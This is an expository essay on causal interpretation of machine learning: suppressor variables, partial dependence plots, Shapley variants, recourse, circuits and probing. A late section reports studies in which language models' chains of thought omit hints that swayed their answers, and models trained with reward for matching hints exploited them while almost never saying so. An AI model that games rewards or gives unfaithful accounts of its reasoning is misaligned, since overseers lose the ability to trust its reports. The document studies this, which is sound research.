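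Suppose age is the only confounder. If everyone were vaccinated, half the population would have a risk of 10% and the other half a risk of 2%, so P(flu | do(vaccinated)) is 6%. If no one were vaccinated, the risk would be 12%. The observed rates of 8.4% and 7.2% instead measure how likely flu is in a person whom we find to be vaccinated or unvaccinated.

Counterfactual questions are harder still, such as whether the vaccine would have prevented flu in an old person who skipped it and fell ill. Even a perfect experiment that found a flu risk of 20% without the vaccine and 10% with it would only show that the probability is between 50% and 100%. It is 50% if the vaccine never causes flu, and 100% if everyone who catches flu with the vaccine would have escaped it without.

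### A readable model with a misleading weight

Adding features can move a model's weights further from the causal truth, although the flu example may suggest that it brings them closer. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses an example that goes back to work by Haufe and others in 2014. Suppose one microphone records a voice s together with the hum n of a fan, and another records only the hum. The features are x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, and the model has to predict the voice, y = s. Let s and n each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability.

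| Voice s | Hum n | x₁ = s + n | x₂ = n | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The model y = x₁ − x₂ is always right. The first microphone alone reveals the voice only when it reads 2 or −2, so a model using only that microphone would have to guess the rest of the time and would be right 75% of the time overall. The second microphone alone is useless for predicting the voice, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the hum. Yet the model gives the two features weights of equal size, +1 and −1. Someone who interpreted the −1 as a causal effect would wrongly conclude that the hum of the fan lowers the voice.

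Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor. It improves predictions by removing noise from another feature, although it is not itself associated with the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model has to correct for age by giving it a weight, even though age is unrelated to the disease.

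A suppressor can have a larger weight than the feature that carries the information. In a noisier version of the example, Wilming and colleagues show that the best possible classifier weights x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 1 to −cσ₁/σ₂, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of that noise. If c is 0.9 and σ₁ is twice σ₂, the weight on the irrelevant feature, x₂, is 1.8 times as large in magnitude as the weight on x₁.

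Post-hoc explanations do not solve this problem. Haufe and colleagues list gradients, LIME, SHAP and several other methods that give importance to suppressors. Generalised additive models, the readable type that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, have the same weakness. All of these methods may describe the model's arithmetic correctly, since it does subtract x₂, but it is a mistake to treat that as a description of the world.

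Haufe and colleagues therefore propose a minimum requirement that a method give importance only to features that are statistically associated with the target. The "pattern" method of 2014 meets this requirement in this example. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, which measures how far the two vary together. The covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the suppressor, x₂, gets no importance.

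Meeting the requirement does not show that a feature is a cause, as its proponents accept. Asthma would have met it, because asthma had a real association with survival. The requirement may also be too strict. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that features can matter jointly even if each is uninformative alone. Suppose a disease occurs in people who carry exactly one of two gene variants, and half the population carries each variant, independently of the other. Half of the people who carry a given variant have the disease, and so do half of those who don't, so neither variant alone is associated with the disease, even though the two together determine it completely. Haufe and colleagues mention complex interactions between genes as something people hope to discover with explanations, but a method that followed their requirement would have to ignore both variants.

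### Opaque models in causal estimates

Transparency doesn't guarantee that a model won't mislead readers about causes, and opaque models can also help to estimate them. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, mention two such uses, known as double machine learning and causal forests.

Double machine learning estimates the effect of a treatment D, such as vaccination, on an outcome Y when many other features X may be confounders. The researcher trains one model to predict the outcome from X and another to predict the treatment from X, normally using one part of the data for training and another for the estimate, so that memorised examples do not distort it. Subtracting the predictions Ŷ and D̂ leaves the part of the outcome and the part of the treatment that X does not account for. The estimated effect is

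θ = Σ(D − D̂)(Y − Ŷ) / Σ(D − D̂)²

For the flu figures, with age as X, this gives −6 percentage points, the same as the adjusted linear model. With hundreds of features instead of one, the two predictive models could be deep neural networks that nobody can read, because they only have to predict well.

A causal forest estimates how the treatment's effect varies between people. It averages the results of many decision trees, which divide people into groups whose treatment effects differ as much as possible. An ideal forest trained on enough data like the flu table would find an effect of −10 points for old people and −2 for young people.

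Both methods assume that X contains every confounder, that it contains nothing the treatment has changed, and that people of every type appear both with and without the treatment. Predictive accuracy cannot confirm the assumption about confounders. If health-conscious people get vaccinated more often and also avoid crowds, and the data contain no sign of this, the estimate will be wrong however accurate the two models are. The researcher must also choose which treatment to study beforehand, so the methods are better suited to testing a causal hypothesis than to finding one.

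### When a plot has a causal reading

Zhao and Hastie also asked when a researcher can read a causal effect from a plot of an ordinary predictive model. They consider the partial dependence plot, a popular way of showing how a model's output depends on one feature. To draw it for vaccination, a researcher takes the records of all 2,000 people, sets vaccination to "yes" in every record, leaves the other features alone and averages the model's predictions. The researcher then does the same with "no". In general, for a model g, a feature value x and the other features cᵢ of each person i, the plot shows

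PD(x) = (1/n) Σ g(x, cᵢ)

Pearl's formula for calculating the effect of an intervention from observational data has the same form:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ E[Y | X = x, C = c] P(C = c)

E is the average value, and the sum is over all combinations c of the other features. For a model that has learned the flu table, the plot shows 6% with vaccination and 12% without, which is exactly the effect of the intervention.

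The formula is valid only if the other features C meet Pearl's back-door criterion. None of them may be a direct or indirect effect of X, and they must block every "back-door path", a chain of causal links that connects X to Y and begins with an arrow into X. In the flu example, the only such path runs from vaccination back to age and on to flu, and including age blocks it. If the model also included the level of flu antibodies in the blood, the plot could show no benefit from vaccination, because vaccination works by raising that level and the plot would hold it fixed.

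The criterion also explains what goes wrong with the microphones. The partial dependence plot for x₂ slopes downwards because the average of x₁ − x₂ falls by 2 as x₂ goes from −1 to +1. But x₁ is what causal researchers call a collider, a common effect of the voice and the hum. Holding a collider fixed creates an association between its causes. If the first microphone reads 0 and the hum is +1, the voice must be −1, even though the hum doesn't affect the voice.

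Zhao and Hastie tried the method on data about house prices in 506 areas around Boston, collected for a study of what people will pay for clean air. They trained three types of opaque model and plotted the predicted price against the concentration of nitrogen oxides. Prices seemed insensitive to pollution up to a concentration of about 0.67 parts per 10 million and then dropped. The original study had assumed a smooth relationship. One of the models also behaved strangely between 0.6 and 0.7. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal.

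Zhao and Hastie's reading assumes that pollution does not cause any other feature in the model, which they consider reasonable. But one feature is the share of poorer residents, and dirty air may raise that share by driving richer households away. If it does, the plot leaves out part of the effect of pollution, and no test of the model's accuracy could reveal the omission. Zhao and Hastie say that such assumptions rest on their own judgement, and they recommend using the plots to suggest hypotheses for a more careful study.

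In the same data, houses further from the city's employment centres cost more on average. But when Zhao and Hastie varied the distance in the model and kept an area's other features fixed, the predicted price fell with distance, with most of the drop very close to the centres. Both results can hold if living near the centre brings more crime, which lowers prices, while people pay extra for a short journey when crime and everything else are equal. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) formalises this distinction between total and direct effects, and proves that partial dependence plots show only a feature's direct effect on the model's output, leaving out any effect that passes through other features. A city planner who wants to know the total effect of a change would need a different plot, which requires a causal diagram.

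### True to the model or true to the data

SHAP involves a similar choice. Calculating a Shapley value requires defining the model's output when only some features are known, which means averaging over the unknown ones. Chen, Janizek and colleagues compare two ways of doing this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). The observational version averages over values that are likely given the known features. The interventional version ignores the connection between known and unknown features, so it may feed the model combinations that never occur, such as a reading of 2 on the first microphone and −1 on the second.

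Chen and colleagues demonstrated the difference on health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Interventional values gave body mass index no credit because the model did not use it, while observational values gave it some because it is correlated with features the model used. Chen and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is true to the model, the observational version is true to the data, and the right choice depends on the application.

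They tested this in two applications. In one, a model of loan defaults, they changed each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average value, one after another, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. The risk fell much more when they used the interventional ranking. This is unsurprising because, for a linear model, that ranking orders features by how much such a change moves the output. The result confirms that an applicant can use the method to answer a question about the bank's model, but it isn't evidence of what causes people to default.

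The other application was closer to scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues started with real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia, picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response by summing their activity and adding noise. They then trained a linear model that uses as few genes as possible and ranked the genes by their Shapley values. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one, and both did better than a random order. When several genes are active together, such a model tends to use only one of them, so a method that is true to the model can miss the real cause. Training a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes had much the same effect as switching to observational values, and took seconds instead of six hours.

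Because Chen and colleagues had chosen the causes in their simulation, they could count the correct answers, which is rarely possible with real drugs. But the simulation excluded the main danger in real data, a hidden cause of both gene activity and drug response. They compared their rankings with a random order but not with a list of the genes most correlated with the response, which a biologist could produce without a model. The experiment therefore does not show that explanations lead to better hypotheses than simpler methods do.

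Being true to the data is also different from being true to causes, as the microphone example shows. When the voice is +1 and the hum is −1, the first microphone reads 0 and the second reads −1. The model outputs +1, against an average of 0, so there is one unit of credit to divide. The interventional version gives all of it to the second microphone, which did not record the voice. The observational version gives each microphone half, because the second reading alone gives no information about the voice but determines it when combined with the first. Both versions give credit to a feature that is unrelated to the voice.

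*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another version, which averages over the values that the unknown features would take if someone set the known ones in the real world. A feature also gets credit for its effect on the output through other features. Calculating this requires a causal diagram, so a researcher has to supply much of the causal knowledge beforehand. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between versions a source of controversy, and lists several earlier papers under the opposite version from the one Chen and colleagues assign them to.

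### Starting from a question about nature

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, think such disputes arise because people confuse auditing a model with using it to learn about the world. An auditor looks for the model's faults and may want to know how it behaves on impossible inputs, but a scientist has no use for properties of the model that correspond to nothing in the world. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore advise scientists to start with a question about the world and then choose an explanation method.

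Their example is a researcher who wants to know how pupils' grades in Portuguese relate to their grades in mathematics. She starts with a linear model, in which each extra point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 points in mathematics (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91). A neural network with all the available features has a much lower error, 8.9 instead of 16.0, but its weights correspond to nothing in the lives of pupils. To learn from it anyway, she proceeds in five steps:

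1. She states the question formally, here as the expected mathematics grade for each Portuguese grade.
2. She checks whether a perfect predictor could answer it, and what else she would need to know. In this case she needs to know how the other features are distributed among pupils with a given Portuguese grade.
3. She designs a calculation that would turn the perfect predictor into the answer.
4. She applies the calculation to the real network and a limited set of data.
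5. She estimates the uncertainty that comes from the imperfect network and from the limited data.

The resulting curve rises clearly between grades 8 and 17 but is very uncertain outside that range, where there are few pupils. For this simple question, she could have averaged the mathematics grades directly, and Freiesleben and colleagues do not claim that the example requires a network. The procedure's real benefit is that it exposes questions a model cannot answer. These include questions about causes, unless the researcher adds assumptions, because even a perfect predictor only captures associations.

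The calculation in the example is a conditional partial dependence plot, which averages over the people who actually have a given feature value. Zhao and Hastie's ordinary plot averages over everyone. The two can be compared on the flu data and the microphones:

| Change in the feature | Ordinary plot | Conditional plot | True effect of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination, from no to yes | −6 points | +1.2 points | −6 points |
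| Hum, from −1 to +1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary plot gives the right causal effect for vaccination but the wrong one for the hum, and the conditional plot does the reverse. The model and its predictions don't show which plot is right, so the reader has to know that age influences vaccination and that the voice and the hum both influence the first microphone.

### Link uncertainty

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that scientists who use a model to understand a phenomenon are mainly held back by "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than by the model's opacity.

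Her main illustration is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Coins of two types lie on a checkerboard, and a coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type. After several rounds the board is segregated, although no coin required a majority of its own type. Everybody can understand this model completely, but when Schelling introduced it, it explained only how segregation could come about, because nobody had shown that real people move for such reasons. Surveys and other empirical work by Clark in the early 1990s provided limited evidence that they do. The model had not changed, but there was now more reason to think it explained segregation in actual cities.

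Sullivan adds that a scientist can learn from the checkerboard without knowing what programming language a computer version uses or what path any one coin takes. She believes the same can hold for deep neural networks, and that an opaque network backed by good evidence may provide more understanding than a transparent model without any. The asthma rule supports her view, since it was perfectly readable, but it took knowledge of how hospitals treat asthmatics to prevent a false conclusion.

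The comparison has a weakness, because people who use Schelling's model know which mechanism it represents, a preference about neighbours, and can look for it in the world. People who use a deep network may not know what pattern produces its predictions, and if they don't, they cannot tell which link to investigate. The asthma rule prompted questions about hospital care only because someone could read it. In later work, Sullivan says that the higher-level features a model relies on do matter, unlike the inner details of its operation. However, identifying those features is a large part of what interpretability researchers are trying to do.

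Whether an opaque model can provide understanding also depends on what counts as understanding. If it is enough to learn that some measurements predict a disease, a well-tested opaque model can provide that. But to be able to explain why the disease occurs, a scientist has to get an explanation out of the model and grasp it, which opacity makes harder.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions the comparison on different grounds, treating machine learning models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities in observations without proposing a mechanism behind them. Schelling invented his mechanism and needed separate evidence that it exists, whereas a trained model starts from data about the phenomenon. If it predicts new cases well, it already has a link to the regularities in them, but it still lacks a link to causes, which good predictions cannot supply.

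Sullivan has since qualified her position. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she argues that the required evidence depends on inductive risk, the harm that would follow from accepting a false conclusion. Greater risk calls for stronger outside evidence and more transparency. A biologist who uses a model to choose the next gene for a laboratory test loses some time and money if the suggestion is wrong, so an opaque model with a decent record may be good enough. A doctor who changes a patient's treatment because of the same suggestion needs much more evidence, preferably from a trial.

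## Causality in the model: what produced this output

Researchers also use the word "causal" when asking which of a model's inputs or internal parts produced a given output. An answer can be correct for the model even if the same causal relationship does not hold in the world.

A hypothetical credit-scoring example shows the difference. A bank has records of 1,000 past loans and uses only one feature, the number of credit accounts a borrower holds.

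| Borrowers | Repaid |
|---|---|
| Four or more accounts | 450 of 500 (90%) |
| Fewer than four accounts | 350 of 500 (70%) |

The bank lends to people whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 85%, so it refuses everyone with fewer than four accounts. For an applicant with two accounts, "too few accounts" is a complete and correct explanation of the refusal. The bank can check this by changing the 2 to a 4 and rerunning the model, which turns the refusal into an acceptance.

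Opening two more accounts may still not make her any more able to repay. Perhaps banks offer more cards to people with steady incomes, who also repay more often. In that case, her chance of repaying stays at 70% however many accounts she opens. Finding out would take a slow and expensive experiment on borrowers, whereas anyone with access to the model can set its inputs to any value and see the result.

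### Changing the decision or changing the outcome

Advice on how to get a better decision from a model is known as recourse. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, compare three ways of choosing it. Let x be the applicant's current features, D the model's decision (1 for acceptance) and L the real outcome (1 for repayment). Each method looks for the cheapest change that meets a condition:

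- A counterfactual explanation is the cheapest new set of features x′ for which D(x′) = 1.
- Causal recourse is the cheapest action a for which P(D = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t, where t is a chosen probability of success. Unlike a counterfactual explanation, it allows for side effects, such as a better job that also increases savings.
- Improvement-focused causal recourse is the cheapest action a for which P(L = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t.

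Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse aim to change the decision, while improvement-focused recourse aims to change the outcome. The counterfactual explanation for our applicant is to open two more accounts. Improvement-focused recourse would instead recommend something that helps her repay, such as clearing an old debt. But the bank's model doesn't use debt, so she could follow this advice and still be refused. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, therefore also use causal knowledge to design the decision system, so that it stays accurate after people act on the advice and real improvement leads to acceptance.

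An action that improves the prediction but not the outcome is gaming. Miller, Milli and Hardt argued in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020) that only causal knowledge can separate gaming from improvement. The bank, for example, can't tell from its records whether opening accounts is gaming. A steady income might explain both the accounts and the repayments, in which case it is. Or spare credit might help people through a bad month, so that opening accounts raises the chance of repaying from 70% to 90%. The records fit both possibilities equally well, and the loans, the model and the explanation are the same in both. Miller, Milli and Hardt proved that any procedure for designing models that encourage improvement has to solve a causal problem of this kind.

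The difference matters to the bank as soon as it retrains its model. Suppose 500 refused applicants open accounts and receive loans, which are then added to the bank's records. If opening accounts is gaming, 350 of them repay, so the repayment rate for people with four or more accounts falls to 800 out of 1,000, or 80%, which is below the bank's threshold. The retrained model then refuses everybody, including people the old model would have accepted. If opening accounts is an improvement, the rate stays at 90% and the advice still works.

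König and colleagues call recourse "performatively valid" if it survives this kind of retraining. They prove that it does when, once a person's new features are known, knowing whether they followed the advice doesn't help predict the outcome. Gaming violates this condition, because people who opened accounts on advice repay at 70% while others with as many accounts repay at 90%. In their experiments, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse often became invalid, while improvement-focused recourse stayed valid in a wide range of settings. But tailoring improvement-focused advice to an individual requires a full causal model of how the features and the outcome arise, and even advice based on group averages requires a causal diagram. Few lenders are likely to have either.

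Explanations that reveal ways to game a model are still useful for auditing. An auditor who wants to know how people could exploit the bank's model needs to know about the accounts, and a method that left out every action without real benefits would hide them. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) therefore distinguishes auditing a model from advising a person. The applicant's own interest is less clear. She may want the loan however she can get it, but if she can't repay it, she will default.

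### Faithful and plausible explanations

Any explanation of a decision should at least be true of the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguish this property, called faithfulness, from plausibility. "Your income is too unstable" might sound more plausible to our applicant than "you have too few accounts", but it would be unfaithful because the bank's model has no information about income.

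Jacovi and Goldberg warn against measuring faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is, or by comparing it with explanations that people wrote themselves. Both methods measure plausibility, because people know how they would have solved the task but not how the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject the idea that an explanation is either faithful or not. An explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, so they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and ask what degree is enough for a given use.

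An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a saliency map that depends on the learned weights should have changed completely. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed when the layers nearest the output were random.

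The maps that survived randomisation looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines in a picture and needs no training. A sharp outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird", which may be why people had found these maps convincing. Passing the test proves little, however, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do. Later summaries have sometimes overstated the result. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) states that saliency maps remain stable when the parameters are random, but this was true of only some methods.

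### What a probe, an intervention and a counterfactual can support

Joshi and colleagues focus mostly on the internal parts of language models. They apply Pearl's three levels to claims about these parts and ask what a researcher can conclude from each kind of evidence. Their argument relies heavily on two terms from statistics. An estimand is the quantity that would answer the researcher's question if it could be calculated exactly. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that a researcher cannot tell apart with the available evidence.

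Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model uses a representation of sentiment, whether a text is positive or negative, when it judges reviews. She could start by training a linear probe on the model's twelfth-layer activations for labelled reviews. In the example that Joshi and colleagues give, the probe classifies 92% of new reviews correctly.

The estimand here is how well a linear classifier can read sentiment from the layer. The result supports the claim that sentiment is decodable there, but not that the model computes sentiment in that layer or uses it in its answers. Models that rely on this information and models in which it is a by-product could both produce the same result. The probe may also be detecting something other than sentiment. If all the positive reviews were about books and all the negative ones about beer, a probe that detected the topic would do just as well.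 Testing the probe on positive reviews of beer would help to tell the two apart.

A researcher could intervene on the model by steering, a common technique that adds a direction v to the activations h. The rest of the network then receives h + αv, where α sets the strength. She estimates the average change in the output over a set of prompts. If the model's judgements become more positive as α increases, she may conclude that adding v changes them under the conditions she tested.

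This still doesn't show that v is the model's own representation of sentiment. The direction may mix sentiment with other concepts, other directions may work equally well, or the addition may push the network into a state that no ordinary review would produce. The experiment also shows only that the change is sufficient to alter the output, not that the model's usual behaviour depends on that part of the network. To test that, she would have to remove the information and see whether the behaviour disappears.

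Finally, she may want to explain one particular output. The model called this review negative, and she wants to know whether it would have called it positive if the activations for sentiment had been different. An average over many reviews can't settle that, because a direction that changes most judgements may leave this one alone. Joshi and colleagues describe the counterfactual calculation in three steps:

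1. Work out from the actual run which background factors led to the output.
2. Change the activation in question.
3. Run the rest of the calculation with those background factors held fixed.

They say that ordinary interventions perform only step 2, and that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

This seems too pessimistic about the activations themselves. A doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, but a researcher can run a network twice on the same review. If she keeps the weights, the text and any random choices fixed, the second run shows what the output would have been with a different activation. To study the effect of sentiment, she also needs to know which change in the activations corresponds to making the review positive without changing its topic or style, and she can't learn that from the rerun. Joshi and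 colleagues list it as an open question when an intervention on activations gives the same answer as a counterfactual.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts sentiment from the activations | Sentiment is decodable from this layer | Whether the model uses it |
| Steering changes the output on average | This intervention affects judgements on the tested prompts | Whether the direction is the model's own representation of sentiment |
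| A rerun on one review with a changed activation gives a different answer | This change would have altered this output | Whether the change affected only sentiment, and whether other reviews behave alike |

The researcher's goal determines how small the equivalence class must be. According to Joshi and colleagues, binary classification only requires that a linear classifier can still separate the two groups. Steering requires the right subspace, a set of directions that together carry the concept, but the individual directions don't need to be meaningful. Editing a single piece of knowledge in the model requires identifying the individual elements.

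Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for each. About 53% could be read as claiming more than the method supported, typically when researchers intervened on a component and wrote that it "performs" a task. This figure depends on how one reads such words. The coding scheme treated "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers only mean that a probe can read the information. Excluding the cases that rested only on conventional wording lowered the figure to 47%. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 made the main classifications, and its agreement with six others was only moderate (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The study measures how readers could misunderstand the papers and doesn't show that the papers' findings are wrong.

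### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even strong evidence from interventions may fit more than one explanation. A circuit is a set of components in a network, together with the connections between them, that reproduces a particular behaviour. Researchers look for circuits to find out how a model performs a task, and they often write about "the" circuit for it, which implies that there is only one.

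Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether such explanations are unique, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It had learned XOR, which gives 1 only if exactly one input is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check separately for each of the two input combinations that should give 1.

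The search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Méloux and colleagues then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a simple logical operation, such as "and" or "or". In total, 45,543 interpretations fitted, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also started instead with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could implement them. They found 159 placements, including some for each algorithm, that passed the standard intervention test perfectly. In this test, the researcher changes an intermediate value in the network and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

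The totals somewhat overstate the problem. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so two circuits that share nearly all their connections can count as incompatible. But two different algorithms also passed the same test in the same network, which is a real conflict for anyone who wants to know how the network computes XOR.

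Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, though only up to four functions. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, where an exhaustive search is impossible.

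Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar result in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They trained a search procedure to find a subnetwork that does this task, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, but both chose the right name every time. Two random selections of this size would share about 46 connections.

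It is less certain that GPT-2 normally uses both subnetworks. The search optimised each one to perform the task with the rest of the network switched off, so it may have found a calculation that the network can do but ordinarily doesn't. The two also aren't simply spare copies of each other. When Chen, Jin and their co-authors removed the smaller one, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names, even though at least 1,193 of the larger one's connections were still in place.

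Circuits with different structures may also work the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for the task of continuing a repeated sequence, varying only how common the words in the sequences were. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two separate rules. The circuits they found in these models differed in function as well as structure.

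*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite for one model and one task. Circuits found with different but defensible settings behaved differently, with agreement barely above chance (a kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Bayat Makou and colleagues have broader evidence, since they used five models and found the same pattern in a second, grammatical task. But the two results may both be right, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the inputs, while *Explanation Multiplicity* changed the researchers' own choices.

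Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model can accept any explanation that works for that purpose. Even for control, though, a circuit may be imprecise. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that removing a circuit made of large components damaged other tasks as much as its own. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific, but few of the neurons recurred across examples of the same task. Someone who wants to know what produced an output also needs evidence against other candidate explanations, which a single successful circuit does not provide.

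### Explanations that language models write about themselves

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. This text is easy to read and often persuasive. Those qualities make it plausible, but they aren't evidence that it faithfully describes how the model produced its answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues ran an early test of whether models' written reasoning reveals what produced their answers. They biased GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards particular answers, either with example questions whose correct answer was always A or with a remark in which the user suggested an answer. Both biases lowered the models' accuracy on 13 tasks. The largest drop, 36 percentage points, occurred when the user suggested a wrong answer to GPT-3.5. The models hardly ever mentioned the bias in their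 written reasoning, and instead gave other arguments for the biased answers.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, adapted this idea to models trained to reason at length. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, or an answer hidden in the file's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the change, and a faithful account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

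Further training helped only a little. Rewarding the model for correct answers raised faithfulness at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. The researchers also trained models in six artificial settings where an incorrect answer earned a reward if it matched a hint. The models learned to exploit this in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

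The test is convincing because the researchers planted the cause themselves, so they knew what it was. It shows that a chain of thought can leave out an important cause, but a mention of the hint would not prove that the rest of the account is accurate. Both models date from early 2025 and have since had several successors, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

Another 2025 study, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* by Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. Models were asked pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. They sometimes answered "yes" to both, or "no" to both, and wrote a coherent argument each time. The rate of these unfaithful pairs was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7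 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

These rates are much lower than the hint experiments might suggest because they measure something different. Anthropic's percentages cover only cases where a hint had changed the answer, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues counted contradictions across ordinary questions. A model could avoid contradicting itself and still leave out what influenced its answer.

Anthropic's hints were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, changed the hints so that a model had to work through several steps to get the answer. The chain of thought then almost always revealed that the model had used the hint. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about long calculations that the model has to write out than about small influences on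 its choice. It may show a developer whether a model cheated on a difficult task, but it often will not show a user whether a professor's opinion swayed a multiple-choice answer.

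## Transferability: whether the model will work elsewhere

Transferability, the third aim on Lipton's list, is about having reason to expect that a model will keep performing well under distribution shift, when the data it is used on differ from its training data. A test score does not provide that reason, because the held-out examples come from the same collection as the training data. Lipton contrasts performing well on such examples with people's ability to apply what they have learned to unfamiliar situations.

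No model works under all conditions. A pneumonia model may work well in another city and still fail in its original hospital after treatment there changes. Transferability therefore has a definite meaning only when someone specifies the new conditions.

### How conditions change

The training data follow some distribution P(x, y), where x is the features and y is the outcome. This distribution is the product of P(x) and P(y | x), and a shift can change either one. If only P(x) changes, for example because a hospital has older patients, a model that estimates the risk correctly for every type of patient will remain correct. A model that was weak on a type of patient that has become common may become less accurate on average. A change in P(y | x) is more serious because patients with the same recorded features now have a different risk, so even a perfect model of the old data will be wrong.

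Moving a model to a different population can change both factors, since another hospital has different patients, equipment and habits. Conditions can also change over time in one place. In Lipton's example of product recommendation, new products arrive and people's preferences change from day to day.

Using a model may change the outcomes it predicts, if people act on its predictions. People may also manipulate the inputs, as borrowers do when they open accounts to raise a credit score. Lipton also mentions image classifiers that did well on ordinary test images but gave wrong answers after researchers altered a picture too slightly for a person to notice. A manipulator looks for the inputs on which a model fails, so good average performance provides little protection.

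### A correct model that does harm

The pneumonia case involves a change caused by using the model. In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 of them with asthma, and 100 places in intensive care. Doctors give all the places to the asthma patients, and 5% of them die. The other 900 patients receive ordinary care, and 10% of them die. Under ordinary care, 20% of the asthma patients would die, but none of them receive it, so this figure is not in the records.

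A model trained on these records predicts a risk of 5% for patients with asthma and 10% for patients without it. Both predictions are right for new patients as long as the doctors decide who gets intensive care. Then the hospital starts giving intensive care places to the patients with the highest predicted risk.

| Patients | Doctors decide | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with asthma | Intensive care, 5 die | Ordinary care, 20 die |
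| 900 without asthma | Ordinary care, 90 die | 100 in intensive care and 800 in ordinary care, 80 to 90 die |
| All 1,000 | 95 die | 100 to 110 die |

The range in the last column covers every possible benefit of intensive care to patients without asthma, from saving none of the 100 to saving all of them. Even in the best case, using the model leads to additional deaths.

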